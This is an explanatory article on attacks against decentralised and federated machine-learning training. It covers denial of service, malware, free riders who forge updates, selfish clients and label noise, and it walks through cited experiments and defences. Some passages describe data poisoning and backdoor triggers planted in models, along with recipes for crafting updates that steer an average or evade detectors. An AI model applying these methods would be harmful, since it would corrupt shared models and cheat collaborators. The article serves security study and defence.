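# Attacks on decentralised AI: denial of service, malware, cheating and low-quality training

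## How decentralised AI works and how it can be attacked

Decentralised AI means training or running machine-learning models on computers that belong to many separate parties, who need not know or trust one another. Hospitals can use it to train a shared diagnostic model without pooling their patient records. Owners of gaming computers can use it to train a language model too large for any one of their machines. Most large models are instead trained in a data centre that a single company owns or rents, where every machine runs that company's software. *A Review on Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in the Era of Large Models* (Aaron Y., 2024) points out that spreading work over many machines does not by itself make a system decentralised, because the usual techniques assume that the machines can trust one another. When the machines belong to strangers, the operator needs to keep saboteurs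 out and give everyone else a reason to do good work.

### Training and running a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. A large language model has billions of them. During training the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss function turns its error into a single number, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that really came next. Calculus then yields the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that records how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

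θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step. The resulting change in the parameters is called the update. A large training run repeats this step tens of thousands of times or more. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

An update is only a list of numbers, so one that took an hour of honest training has the same form as one that somebody copied or made up. This causes most of the problems in decentralised training.

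### Ways of dividing the work

In federated learning, a central server sends the current parameters to many clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns only the update, and the server averages the updates. Combining many updates into one, by averaging or any other method, is called aggregation. Some versions have no server, and clients exchange parameters with their neighbours instead. Keeping the data on the clients protects privacy, but it also prevents the aggregator from seeing how a client produced its update. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) identifies this lack of visibility as the reason federated learning is vulnerable to poisoning, the deliberate corruption of data or updates.

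Data parallelism gives each participant the whole model and a different portion of the data. Inside a data centre, the machines exchange gradients after every batch of examples, but home connections are far too slow for that. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model of 671 billion parameters this way over 60-megabit links would take about 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo cuts the traffic about 500-fold by letting each participant take up to 500 steps alone before sharing the accumulated change, known as a pseudo-gradient. The drawback for security is that each participant hands over the combined result of hundreds of steps that no one else supervised.

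Pipeline parallelism divides the model among participants, so nobody needs a machine large enough for all of it. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, passes intermediate results (activations) to the next stage, and later passes gradients back. A bad participant spoils every example that passes through its stage, rather than only its own share of the training as in data parallelism.

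Shared reinforcement learning usually comes later, to improve the reasoning of a model that already writes fluently. Participants generate several answers to the same question, a program scores each answer against the others in its group, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating answers takes much of the computing time and is easy to distribute among participants. INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, drew answers from more than 800 machines by Epoch AI's count. The data participants exchange can be ordinary text. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a study of attacks on such systems, mentions a few test deployments but no active system that paid its participants as of November 2025.

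Trained models can also run on strangers' machines. A customer sends a question to a provider, which runs the model and charges for the answer. The customer cannot easily verify that the provider ran the promised model. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI systems built on blockchains, identifies this difficulty as specific to the decentralised setting.

### One training round, from local work to aggregation

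The company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in May and June 2026, in one of the best documented open training runs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training system. The system split the model into seven pipeline stages and kept copies of each stage on several machines, so it combined pipeline and data parallelism. Machines called workers held the stages, while machines called trainers held no parameters and carried data from one stage to the next.

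A newcomer first applies to a central admission server, the Authorizer. The server checks the machine's memory and connection, and that it runs an unmodified copy of the software. It then assigns the machine a stage and issues a signed credential. An attacker could flood the server with requests, enrol the same machine owner under many names, or disguise an altered program as the real one. Once admitted, the newcomer downloads the current parameters of its stage. An attacker who tampered with that download, or with the software package before it, would harm the newcomer's own computer.

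The round begins when a trainer draws a piece of text from its share of the dataset. Whoever controls which text is drawn can poison the data. The trainer sends the text to a worker in the first stage, receives activations back, forwards them to a worker in the second stage, and so on to the last stage, which computes the loss. Gradients then return along the same route. Any worker on the route can send back false activations or gradients, answer late, or not answer.

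Each worker keeps the gradients for its own layers and publishes a count of the examples it has processed. When the counts in a stage add up to 2,048, every worker there adjusts its own copy of the parameters. An inflated count would therefore end the batch early. The copies slowly drift apart, so every 20 steps the workers of a stage average 5% of their parameters, a different 5% each time:

θ_avg = (w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

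Each worker's weight w is the number of examples it has processed since the last averaging, so the same inflated count would also pull the average towards the cheating worker's own copy. A worker can distort the result more directly by sending false parameters. The machines that compute the average could also send wrong values to every worker, which is one reason it matters that Avraham and colleagues used only Pluralis' machines for that job. They said they did this for reliability, because if an averaging machine disappeared halfway through, its slice of the parameters would go unaveraged for the whole stage.

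One dishonest worker can control a plain average. Suppose the parameters from n workers are averaged with equal weight, and one worker wants the result to equal some target t. It sends n·t minus the sum of everyone else's parameters, which makes the average exactly t. The worker has to know or guess what the others will send, but an approximate guess works nearly as well.

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may depart from the protocol in any way, through malice or through fault. The usual defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that discards or limits outlying contributions. Such rules generally depend on honest participants outnumbering the rest, so they are vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one party opens many accounts and poses as many participants. Aaron Y. lists three remedies: certificates from a trusted authority, tests of each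 machine's capacity, and entry fees. Pluralis used versions of the first two. It ties each machine's cryptographic key to an account on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the run required at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The hardware requirement was probably the better barrier, because a second graphics card of that size costs much more than a second account.

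Attackers can also exploit the way a system awards credit. In *Running Agora*, Pluralis promises contributors "compute points" once their machine starts processing data and "presence points" from the moment it joins, so a machine earns some points just for being connected.

### Four classes of attack

Denial of service makes a system slow or unusable. The attacker may flood a server with requests, submit questions that take a lot of computation to answer, or leave while others are waiting. This first affects availability, so people cannot use the service or continue the training when they need to. The attacker seldom earns anything inside the system, but may be a competitor or extortionist who gains outside it, or someone who wants the project to fail.

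Malware is software that acts against the owner of the computer it runs on. It can reach participants through the programs and model files they download to take part. The attacker gains control of a machine, and with it passwords, private data or computing power. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) warned in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* that intruders could use hacked machines for training without the owners noticing, much as networks of hijacked computers already mine cryptocurrency. Malware first compromises the machine's integrity, since the machine no longer does what its owner thinks it does. The machine may stay available, which benefits an attacker who wants its computing power.

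Cheating means taking a reward or a service without doing the work that earns it. A free rider sends an invented or copied update and collects the finished model or the payment. A dishonest inference provider runs a small model and bills for a large one. The cheater gains money or tokens, or saves electricity. The immediate damage is to integrity, because the records include work that was never done or the answer comes from the wrong model. Availability can also suffer later if honest participants tire of subsidising the cheaters and leave.

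Low-quality training covers contributions that make the shared model worse. This can happen by accident, when a participant has mislabelled data, broken hardware or an outdated copy of the parameters, or deliberately, which is called poisoning. A poisoner may want the model to fail generally or to contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Both harm the model's integrity first, and a backdoor can be hard to notice because the model otherwise appears to work normally. Lui and colleagues trained a small image classifier on pictures of clothing after planting a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in 0.5% of the training data. The trigger worked 98.4% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 91.7%. The experiment ran on a laptop without a network of participants, but an operator who monitors only overall accuracy would also miss such a backdoor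 in a larger system.

### Malice, self-interest and honest failure

These classes describe what goes wrong but reveal little about motive, and a coordinator usually sees only the behaviour. During the Pluralis run, 612 internet addresses sent 3.3 million requests to join, around 100,000 on a typical day. Most of this traffic was probably software retrying, though it resembles a flood attack in a server log. The run being full accounted for 89% of the rejections, and single applicants often sent thousands of requests before getting in. Near step 40,000, a large group of outside machines left at once and the training loss jumped, then recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues list a contributor's decision to withdraw, a provider's outage and a network glitch as possible causes of such departures.

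Slow machines did more lasting harm to the shared directory, spread across participants' computers, that participants used to find each other. Lookups took nine to ten times as long once outsiders joined. Even honest newcomers could damage the model because their parameters were out of date when they joined, so the system gave them no weight in the average for their first 500 steps.

A rule that acts only on behaviour can handle much of this. One such rule removed workers that failed two of their last three averaging rounds, whatever the reason. Motive still matters because it affects how participants respond to the rule. Changing the limit doesn't affect how often a bad connection fails, but a saboteur who knows the limit can fail one round, complete two and fail again. A free rider will work honestly if cheating is no longer profitable. *iDML* (2023), a design for rewarding participants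 in decentralised learning, accordingly separates attacks on the reward mechanism from attacks on the learning. Better pay rules can deter someone motivated by money, but not someone willing to lose money to plant a backdoor or a contributor who doesn't know that a memory chip has failed.

### How published reviews divide the subject

The literature has no agreed list of attacks. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) divides them into two main classes, attacks on the privacy of data and attacks on the model, which leaves no obvious place for free riders. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, treat malicious attackers and free riders as separate problems under one heading, verifiability. Aaron Y. covers the same problems in three chapters, with poisoning and Sybil attacks under security, fake or low-quality data under incentives, and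 falsified results under the verification of computation.

Papers disagree most about denial of service. Ryabinin and Gusev named it in 2020 as a known danger for any peer-to-peer network. Lui and colleagues list threats at each stage of a model's life and leave it out, though they include participants who manipulate the scheduling of shared hardware. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of pipeline stages, defines it as any attempt to impede or halt training, which covers most of the harmful updates that other authors call poisoning. The same act can therefore count as an attack on availability in one paper and on integrity in another. Both descriptions can be right, since a corrupted update that makes the loss explode also stops the run.

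*Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) claims that blockchains are inherently robust against denial of service because they have no single point of failure. At most, this is true of the ledger itself, and a training network can also depend on systems outside the ledger. In Psyche, a training network built by the company Nous Research, a program on the Solana blockchain keeps the agreed state of the run, while machines exchange training data over a separate peer-to-peer network, according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. An attacker who cannot stop Solana can still try to flood the individual machines.

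Neither Lui and colleagues nor Aaron Y. gives malware its own heading, perhaps because it arrives through ordinary software channels and has little to do with the training protocol. Both write much more about privacy attacks, in which one participant reconstructs another's data. These attacks fall outside the four classes above.

### How large these systems are, and who runs them

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training runs at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional runs, but that their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional runs. Covenant-72B, which had 72 billion parameters and anonymous paid contributors, was the largest permissionless run (one that anyone can join without approval) of early 2026. 0G Labs (2026) claims the broader title of largest decentralised model for a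 107-billion-parameter model that it dates to July 2025.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its exposure to attack, though, because it doesn't determine how many strangers take part in training. Nous Research used Psyche for the later training of Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model, on just 24 nodes spread over data centres. Pluralis' earlier and smaller run, of 7.5 billion parameters, used more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards, according to Pluralis. Pluralis-8B processed 500 billion tokens in 40 days with the help of 330 outside machines, at most about 60 at a time. Its September 2026 successor, Pluralis-13B, was a shorter test of a new design and processed 62.4 billion tokens, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*.

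Outside contributors' share of the computing power behind Pluralis-8B grew during the run. At one point the run's public dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, credited 92% of the computing power to Pluralis and 8% to contributors. That figure probably comes from the first days, when outsiders had only begun to join, because the dashboard listed 61 machines at the time, barely more than the 56 that Pluralis had run alone before letting others join. For a later, stable stretch of the run, Avraham and colleagues report the computing power in each stage. The 24 Pluralis machines in the first and last stages supplied 12,091 trillion operations per second, or about 504 each. If the company's 20 machines in the middle stages were equally fast, Pluralis supplied roughly 22,200 of the total 39,749 trillion, or 56%.

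Contributors could join only the five middle stages, which contained 20 of the model's 32 layers. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, the averaging and the admission server, and the dashboard listed the trainers as Pluralis's too, so outsiders had no part in choosing the data or computing the loss. Each middle stage had four Pluralis machines and around twelve from contributors, who by the same estimate supplied about 64% of the computing power in those stages. Robust aggregation stops being reliable when strangers are in the majority, and in any case the system used a weighted average instead.

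The main protection for those layers was a check on participants' software when they joined, which is hard to make reliable because the software runs on someone else's computer. Pluralis' *Overview* describes defence against participants who join in order to disrupt training as "not yet implemented". Pluralis-8B's training loss closely tracked that of a conventional reference run for as long as the reference run lasted, and finished at 2.41. This is good evidence that the method can tolerate unreliable participants, but very little evidence about how it would handle hostile ones.

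In the newer design described in Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, workers pass activations directly to each other, and the first stage feeds in the training text itself. A central Metadata Store on Pluralis' own machines replaces the slow shared directory. It limits how often anyone may call it and verifies a signature on every record. Slow contributors can no longer slow the directory down for everyone, but every worker now depends on one service to find the next worker.

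## Federated learning clients that submit fake updates

A client in federated learning pays for its own computing and risks revealing private data through its updates. The server then gives the shared model to every client, including any that did no training. A client can therefore get the model more cheaply by skipping the training and sending a fake update. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, point out that a hospital with excellent records may also be reluctant to use its money and data to improve a model for others whose records are poor.

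Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, separate free riders that have no data from those that have data and withhold it. *SMTFL* (2025) adds clients that have too little data and pass off training on public datasets as their own contribution. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, calls a client a dynamic free rider if it trains honestly at first and stops later, when its budget shrinks or a partner becomes a competitor. Organisations that train together usually sign contracts, but the server can't tell from a contract whether the training took place.

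### What free riders send

In round T the server sends out the shared model w_T. Each client returns a new set of parameters, and the server treats the difference from w_T as that client's update. The simplest fake is to return w_T unchanged. It has the right format and scores exactly as well as the shared model if the server tests it on sample data. A server that measures how far each client's parameters have moved from w_T will catch it, since honest updates get small late in training but don't reach exactly zero. Free riders can evade this check by adding a little random noise.

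A free rider can also send random values, drawing every entry of the update from a narrow range, plus or minus 0.001 in Nakamura's tests. If the range is well chosen, the update is about as large as an honest one, but its direction is wrong. Honest clients tend to move the model in related directions, while a random update to a large model points almost at right angles to all of them.

A better fake copies the movement of the shared model itself. The free rider keeps the last two models it received, subtracts the older from the newer, and submits the difference as its own update:

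fake update = w_T − w_(T−1)

A free rider can submit the average of the updates that everyone sent in the previous round, so the fake's size and direction come from real training. Averaging also cancels many of the peculiarities of individual datasets, so the fake can look more typical than an honest client's update. Two free riders using this method send identical updates, which makes them easier to detect, but adding different noise to each copy hides the match.

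Robust aggregation is a poor defence against fake updates, because a copied average lies near the middle of the updates rather than among the outliers.

### When free riding slows training and when it does lasting harm

Suppose ten clients have equal weight. Seven train honestly and their average update is u, while three return the model unchanged. The server computes:

averaged step = (7u + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.7u

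If the three free riders had trained on similar data, the step would have been about u, so the model now moves 70% as far each round and needs about 43% more rounds to get to the same place. The end point need not change, because the average update only reaches zero when the seven honest clients have nothing left to improve. More rounds won't help if the free riders held data that nobody else has, such as the only records of a rare disease, because the model never learns from that data.

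Three clients that copy the last movement have a different effect:

new step = 0.7u + 0.3 × previous step

When the honest updates stay at u from round to round, the previous step is also u, so the new step is u too. Training continues at full speed, with no slowdown that might reveal the copying. The copied updates do harm when the honest clients change direction, because 30% of each step still follows the old direction.

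Noise can do more lasting damage. If each of the three free riders adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in each parameter of the averaged model has a standard deviation of about 0.17σ. Honest updates are usually much larger than this early in training, but they shrink later. Unless the free riders reduce their noise too, it keeps moving the model away from the solution. Honest clients partly correct this in the next round, but each round also adds new noise.

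Jia, Fang and Gong (2023), in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested an extreme form of fake update. Six of 20 clients sent random values with a standard deviation of 200 while the group trained models to classify small photographs into ten categories. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 62.7% to about 9%, no better than guessing. When clients took the median of each parameter instead, the honest clients' models still reached 61.7%. A free rider would be unlikely to send noise this large, because the noise would ruin the model the free rider hopes to obtain.

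Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya say that training usually converges despite free riders but produces a worse model, which fits the arithmetic. They give no figures for the loss of quality.

### Detecting free riders by simulating their updates

Nakamura's detector, S2-WEF, requires each client to upload a table of counts with its model as further evidence of its training. A client trains in many small steps, and at each step its software adds one to the count for every weight in the second-to-last layer that changed by more than the average amount. A free rider that invents its model has no steps to count, so it must make up the table too. The obvious forgery gives every weight either zero or the maximum count.

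The server has a record of the global models it has sent out, so it can compute the table that a client copying the last movement would produce. It scores each client on similarity to this simulated fake, which catches copied movements, and on deviation from the other clients' tables, which catches random values and noise. It then tries to divide the clients into two groups by their scores. If the groups are clearly separate, the server flags the more unusual one, and removes its updates from the average if at least half its members also fail one of two threshold tests.

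The main test used handwritten digits (MNIST), census records for predicting income (Adult) and two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Ten clients trained honestly for two rounds, then one became a free rider for the rest of the run, which lasted 50 to 100 rounds. Nakamura tried five attacks, including a new one that builds the copied movement in small noisy steps to make the forged table look more natural. Each attack was tested on each dataset with the data spread evenly across clients and again with it spread unevenly. This made 40 settings, each repeated with five random seeds.

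The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of accusations that were correct with the share of free riding that the server caught. A perfect score is 1. S2-WEF averaged at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 settings and 0.861 in the other, which tested noisy copies of the current model on unevenly spread census data. One of the five runs caused most of that drop, because an honest client's table happened to resemble the simulated fake. In further tests of the new attack on Adult and CIFAR-10, F1 stayed above 0.95 with up to 40% of clients free riding. The method assumes that free riders are always in the minority.

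It performs worse when there are no free riders. The server then wrongly flagged 8.8% of clients on the census data and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, which in a group of ten excludes nearly one honest client per round on average. The deviation test probably contributes to this because its threshold sits slightly below the highest score in the round, so the highest-scoring client always fails, even if nobody has cheated.

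The false accusations did little harm to the model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% with no attack and no defence, 90.1% with the defence alone, and 89.7% with the defence and one free rider. Nakamura didn't report accuracy with a free rider and no defence, so it is unclear how much damage the defence prevented.

A more patient attacker might still get through, because the client supplies its own table of counts. Nakamura acknowledges that an attacker could train honestly for a while, learn what its real tables look like and forge similar ones later. The server could make this harder by choosing a different layer each time. The attacker would then have to prepare forgeries for many layers, which for a large model could take more work than honest training.

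### What earlier detectors missed

Older methods mostly assumed that a free rider never trains. One from 2019, STD-DAGMM, trains a neural network on updates that must be known to be honest, then flags updates that do not fit the pattern. Other methods need a test dataset on the server, or side information about each client's data and hardware.

S2-WEF's direct predecessor, WEF-defense (2024), needs none of these. It compares clients' tables of counts with one another, but adds them up over all rounds, so a few honest rounds at the start can hide later cheating. Nakamura therefore tested a version that compares the tables one round at a time. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly spread data, this version scored 0 against copied movements, while S2-WEF scored 0.984. STD-DAGMM scored 0.583, but Nakamura redistributed the data between its preparation and the test, which may have put it at a disadvantage.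 Simulation helped only under certain conditions. On CIFAR-100 in the main test, the one-round version did as well as S2-WEF against every attack.

A free rider can also do a small amount of real training. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tested a client that duplicated a handful of examples until its dataset looked as large as the others. This would fool a server that judges contributions by the amount of data. The paper's method scores the updates instead, and it usually identified the one free rider among five clients, though less reliably early in training. S2-WEF might struggle to detect this kind of client, because the client does take training steps and can submit a genuine table.

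Catching a free rider may not remove its reason to cheat. Under S2-WEF, a flagged client still downloads the same shared model as everyone else. The server could instead reward clients according to their measured contribution, but this gives them a reason to manipulate the score. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes how a client that sees the other updates first can craft an update that raises its own score or lowers someone else's. Networks that pay for training, such as the one behind Covenant-72B, also have to deal with participants who copy others' updates.

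### Proving who trained an adapter

A system can ask participants to prove that they did the work instead of looking for signs of cheating. Lui and colleagues compared four ways of doing this in a test of stolen adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a large model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The base model in the test, Qwen2.5-7B, takes up about 14 gigabytes and each adapter only about 10 megabytes, so a thief can easily copy an adapter, submit it and claim the reward for training it.

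Watermarking trains the adapter to give particular answers to a few secret prompts. If a suspect adapter gives the same answers, it probably came from the owner. Lui and colleagues used ten prompts about animals and ten about food. But the adapter has to learn something unrelated to its job, and its loss on ordinary test examples rose from 1.710 to 1.924.

With commit-and-reveal, a participant first publishes a commitment to the adapter, typically a hash. A hash is a short code computed from the file, which changes if any part of the file changes and doesn't reveal the contents. The participant publishes the adapter itself only after the deadline for commitments, when it is too late for anyone who copies it to commit to it. The method shows who had the file by a certain time, but not who trained it, so a thief who steals the adapter early and commits first would appear to be the owner.

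In proof of learning, the trainer logs the data used, the settings and the model's state at intervals as evidence that it did the work. A verifier can then pick a stretch of the logged training, repeat it and check whether it leads to the next recorded state. Different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to allow small differences, which a forger can try to exploit. The method's security is disputed. *OVIG* (2026) cites a 2023 paper titled *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

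A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a precise mathematical statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The statement could in principle be "I obtained this adapter by running this training program on this data", but it could also be something much easier to prove. The strength of the evidence depends on which statement the prover chose.

All four methods detected every theft in the test, at very different costs:

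| Method | Loss on test examples | Time to protect | Extra storage | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.710 | – | – | – |
| Watermarking | 1.924 | 893 s | 0.005 MB | under 0.001 s |
| Commit-and-reveal | 1.710 | 6,247 s | 12.9 MB | 0.050 s |
| Proof of learning | 1.697 | 4,498 s | 0.007 MB | 0.010 s |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 1.710 | 0.18 s | 0.0006 MB | 0.092 s |

Lui and colleagues conclude that zero-knowledge proofs offer the best overall balance of efficiency and privacy. The appendix doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In it, they report only that the proof verified "model properties", without naming the properties or showing that the proof covered training. Training the adapter took four passes through the examples in groups of eight, which comes to 100 updates using a model with billions of parameters. A laptop could not plausibly prove all of that computation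 in 0.18 seconds. The proof more likely covered some small fact about the finished adapter, which might help to settle who owns it but would not show that anyone had trained it.

The figures for proof of learning should also be read with caution. If training took up most of the 4,498 seconds, each update took about 45 seconds, so a check lasting 0.010 seconds cannot have repeated one. The stored evidence, at 0.007 megabytes, is also far too small to contain a copy of the adapter. The check probably compared hashes or summary values. This may be enough to catch a thief who has no log, but a thief who forges one would be harder to catch.

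The experiment was also very small, using 200 training conversations, 1,000 test examples and one MacBook Pro. Lui and colleagues report detection as a yes or no for each method and do not say how many thefts they staged. "Perfect detection" could therefore be based on only a few thefts, none by someone who knew the defence and tried to defeat it.

Clients can also use watermarks to claim credit in joint training. In *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied a setting where clients run the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest. Each client adds a secret visual pattern to some of its images and gives those images the same chosen label. If the finished model later responds to the pattern with that label, the client can argue that its data went into the model. Tang and colleagues detected more than 95% of watermarks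 in most settings.

The watermark is good evidence that a client took part, but weaker evidence that it contributed anything useful, since a client could put most of its effort into the watermark. Embedding one uses the same technique as planting a backdoor, so a server that filters out hidden triggers to stop poisoning may also erase honest clients' proof of participation. If the server allows hidden triggers, poisoners can claim that theirs are watermarks.

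### Clients that want a better model than their rivals

A free rider is content for everyone to have a good model, but a bank that trains a fraud detector with other banks may want its own to be better than theirs. Jia and colleagues studied this in a system without a server, where clients send their models directly to each other. Their selfish clients exchange real models among themselves and send specially altered ones to everyone else. They harm the others' models to get ahead, but need to keep those models good enough to learn from.

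For each honest client, the attackers choose the model ŵ that they want it to end up with after aggregation. They minimise:

‖ŵ − w‖² − λ‖ŵ − w̃‖²

Here w is the honest client's model before aggregation, and w̃ is the model it would have after combining only honest clients' models. The first term keeps the client's model close to w, so that the client continues to send out something useful. The second pushes it away from w̃, and λ sets how strongly. With λ at zero, the client finishes each round with exactly the model that its own local training produced. Jia and colleagues used this setting against plain averaging, and honest clients ended with 32.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 30.7% they reached training alone.

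Six of the 20 clients were selfish. When everyone took the median of each parameter, all clients reached 64.4% without an attack. Under attack, the honest clients fell to 42.5% and the selfish ones to 54.3%, which was still better than the 50.5% the selfish clients achieved by training only among themselves. The attackers finished nearly 12 points ahead of the honest clients but lost ten points compared with honest cooperation, so the attack makes sense only for someone who cares more about being ahead than about having the best possible model.

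The median blocks extreme values but leaves attackers plenty of room to shift the result within the normal range. With 14 honest values for a parameter, the median lies between the seventh and eighth largest. If six attackers all send higher values, it moves to between the fourth and fifth largest honest values. Honest clients might have produced the same result, so it doesn't look suspicious, but the attackers can make a similar shift in every parameter, in whichever direction suits them. Four more elaborate defences also failed, leaving the selfish clients between 7 and 19 points ahead. The attackers wait until training has begun to level off before they start, so they first benefit from everyone's help.

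*FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) brought the idea to systems with a central server. The server sends everyone the same model, so attackers cannot keep a better one simply by choosing whom to deceive. Instead, they upload corrupted updates while secretly training private models together, then combine the predictions of several models into one. When 40% of 50 clients attacked a system using Bulyan, a robust aggregation rule, the shared model reached only 16.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the attackers' own reached 51.6%. Without an attack, the shared model would have reached 59.4%. This test exceeded the limits of Bulyan's mathematical guarantee, which applies only when attackers make up less than a quarter of the group. With 20% attacking, their largest advantage under any of the six aggregation rules was 4.3 points.

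The attackers may also have gained little from the shared model. In the same attack at 40%, their accuracy stayed between 51.6% and 52.2% under all six rules, although the shared model's accuracy varied from 16% to 42%. Most of their performance probably came from pooling their own data, which they could have done without joining.

*Power to the Clients* (2025) describes "dictator" clients that erase everyone else's contributions to the shared model and preserve their own. A single dictator can take over the model, but if every client tries to do this, the model learns nothing.

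Jia and colleagues suggest two defences. Cryptography could force each client to send the same model to everyone, which would weaken the attack but not stop it, because the attackers could still agree to send everyone the same harmful model. Clients could also train inside secure hardware that certifies which program produced an update. This would expose free riders too, since their updates do not come from the agreed training program, but it would not detect a client that ran the right program on bad data.

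## Federated learning clients that train badly

A client can run the agreed program without cheating and still make the shared model worse. Its labels may be wrong, or its dataset may be too small or unlike the other clients' data. It may take too few training steps or start from an out-of-date copy of the model. Unlike a free rider, such a client does train the model, and its owner often doesn't know anything is wrong.

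### How poor training gets into the shared model

The standard aggregation method, FedAvg, averages the clients' parameters and weights each client by the size of its dataset:

θ_new = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + n_Kθ_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

θ_k stands for the parameters that client k sends back, and n_k for its number of training examples. The formula does not account for quality, so a hospital with 10,000 carelessly labelled examples has ten times the influence of one with 1,000 carefully labelled examples.

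Each training example pushes up the model's score for the labelled class and pushes down its scores for the other classes. The strength of each push is the gap between the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest) and the probability the model assigned. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a cat a 70% chance of being a cat and 20% of being a dog. The correct label raises the cat score with a strength of 0.3. The label "dog" lowers the cat score with a strength of 0.7 and raises the dog score with a strength of 0.8. So once a model is mostly right, a wrong label pushes harder than a right one. Random mistakes partly cancel because they push towards many different classes, but consistent mistakes add up, as when a clinic always records one disease as another.

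A client with very little data tends to memorise it. Weighting clients by dataset size limits the damage, since a client with 50 of 10,000 examples gets a weight of only 0.5%. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* also lists equal weighting as an option, which would give the same client a weight of 10% in a group of ten.

Unrepresentative data can harm a model even when every label is correct. A client whose pictures are nearly all cats can lower its loss by predicting "cat" for almost everything, and averaging across clients removes only part of this bias. In *FedSIR*, Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among ten clients and trained a ResNet-18 image classifier for 100 rounds. With the original labels, plain averaging reached 88.3% accuracy when the ten classes were divided fairly evenly among the clients, but only 76.3% when they were divided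 very unevenly.

When one client takes 20 training steps and the others take 200, its copy of the model changes only about a tenth as much, so the shared model learns little from that client's data. If the slow clients have something in common, such as being old phones, the finished model may work less well for their owners.

A client that trains from an out-of-date copy of the model can cancel the other clients' progress. Suppose one parameter has risen from 0 to 5 over several rounds, and each client's training adds 1. Four clients start from 5 and send back 6, while a fifth starts from the old value of 0 and sends back 1. The average is (6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 1) / 5 = 5, so the parameter does not change. If clients send only the change they made, all five send +1 and the parameter rises to 6, although the fifth client still calculated its change from the out-of-date model.

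### How much damage wrong labels do

In their main experiment, Gholami and colleagues left the labels correct at three of the ten clients and corrupted between 30% and 90% of the labels at the other seven. The classes were spread moderately unevenly across the clients.

| Corrupted labels at the seven clients | Accuracy with plain averaging | Accuracy with FedSIR |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83.1% | 84.1% |
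| 50% | 80.8% | 83.9% |
| 60% | 77.4% | 83.6% |
| 70% | 71.6% | 83.5% |
| 80% | 62.4% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 40.2% | 83.2% |

The FedSIR paper proposes a method for finding and correcting bad labels. In its experiments, plain averaging reached 86.8% accuracy when all clients had correct labels, but only 78.7% when the seven clients with bad labels were left out. A coordinator who knew exactly which clients had bad labels would do better to keep them when half their labels were wrong, but to drop them when 60% were wrong. Defences that simply exclude suspects can therefore reduce accuracy, because a careless client is often more useful than none.

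At the other extreme, the seven clients did far more harm than leaving them out would have. If the corrupted labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, then at 90% corruption pictures of cats are labelled with every class equally often. The labels then contain no information about the pictures, but training still fits the model to them.

In *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise*, Amgain, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) also varied the number of bad clients. They again trained ResNet-18, using 100 clients, of which ten trained in each round. For each bad client, they drew an error rate at random between a set minimum and 100%, then replaced that share of its labels with random ones. The third column below gives the average share of labels replaced across all clients, which follows from this procedure. PathMNIST is a collection of microscope images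 of tissue.

| Bad clients | Minimum share replaced at each | Average share replaced overall | CIFAR-10 accuracy | PathMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 42% | 70.2% | 92.0% |
| 70% | 50% | 53% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| 85% | 20% | 51% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| 85% | 50% | 64% | 53.7% | 87.8% |
| 100% | 20% | 60% | 53.4% | 87.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 41.9% | 80.6% |

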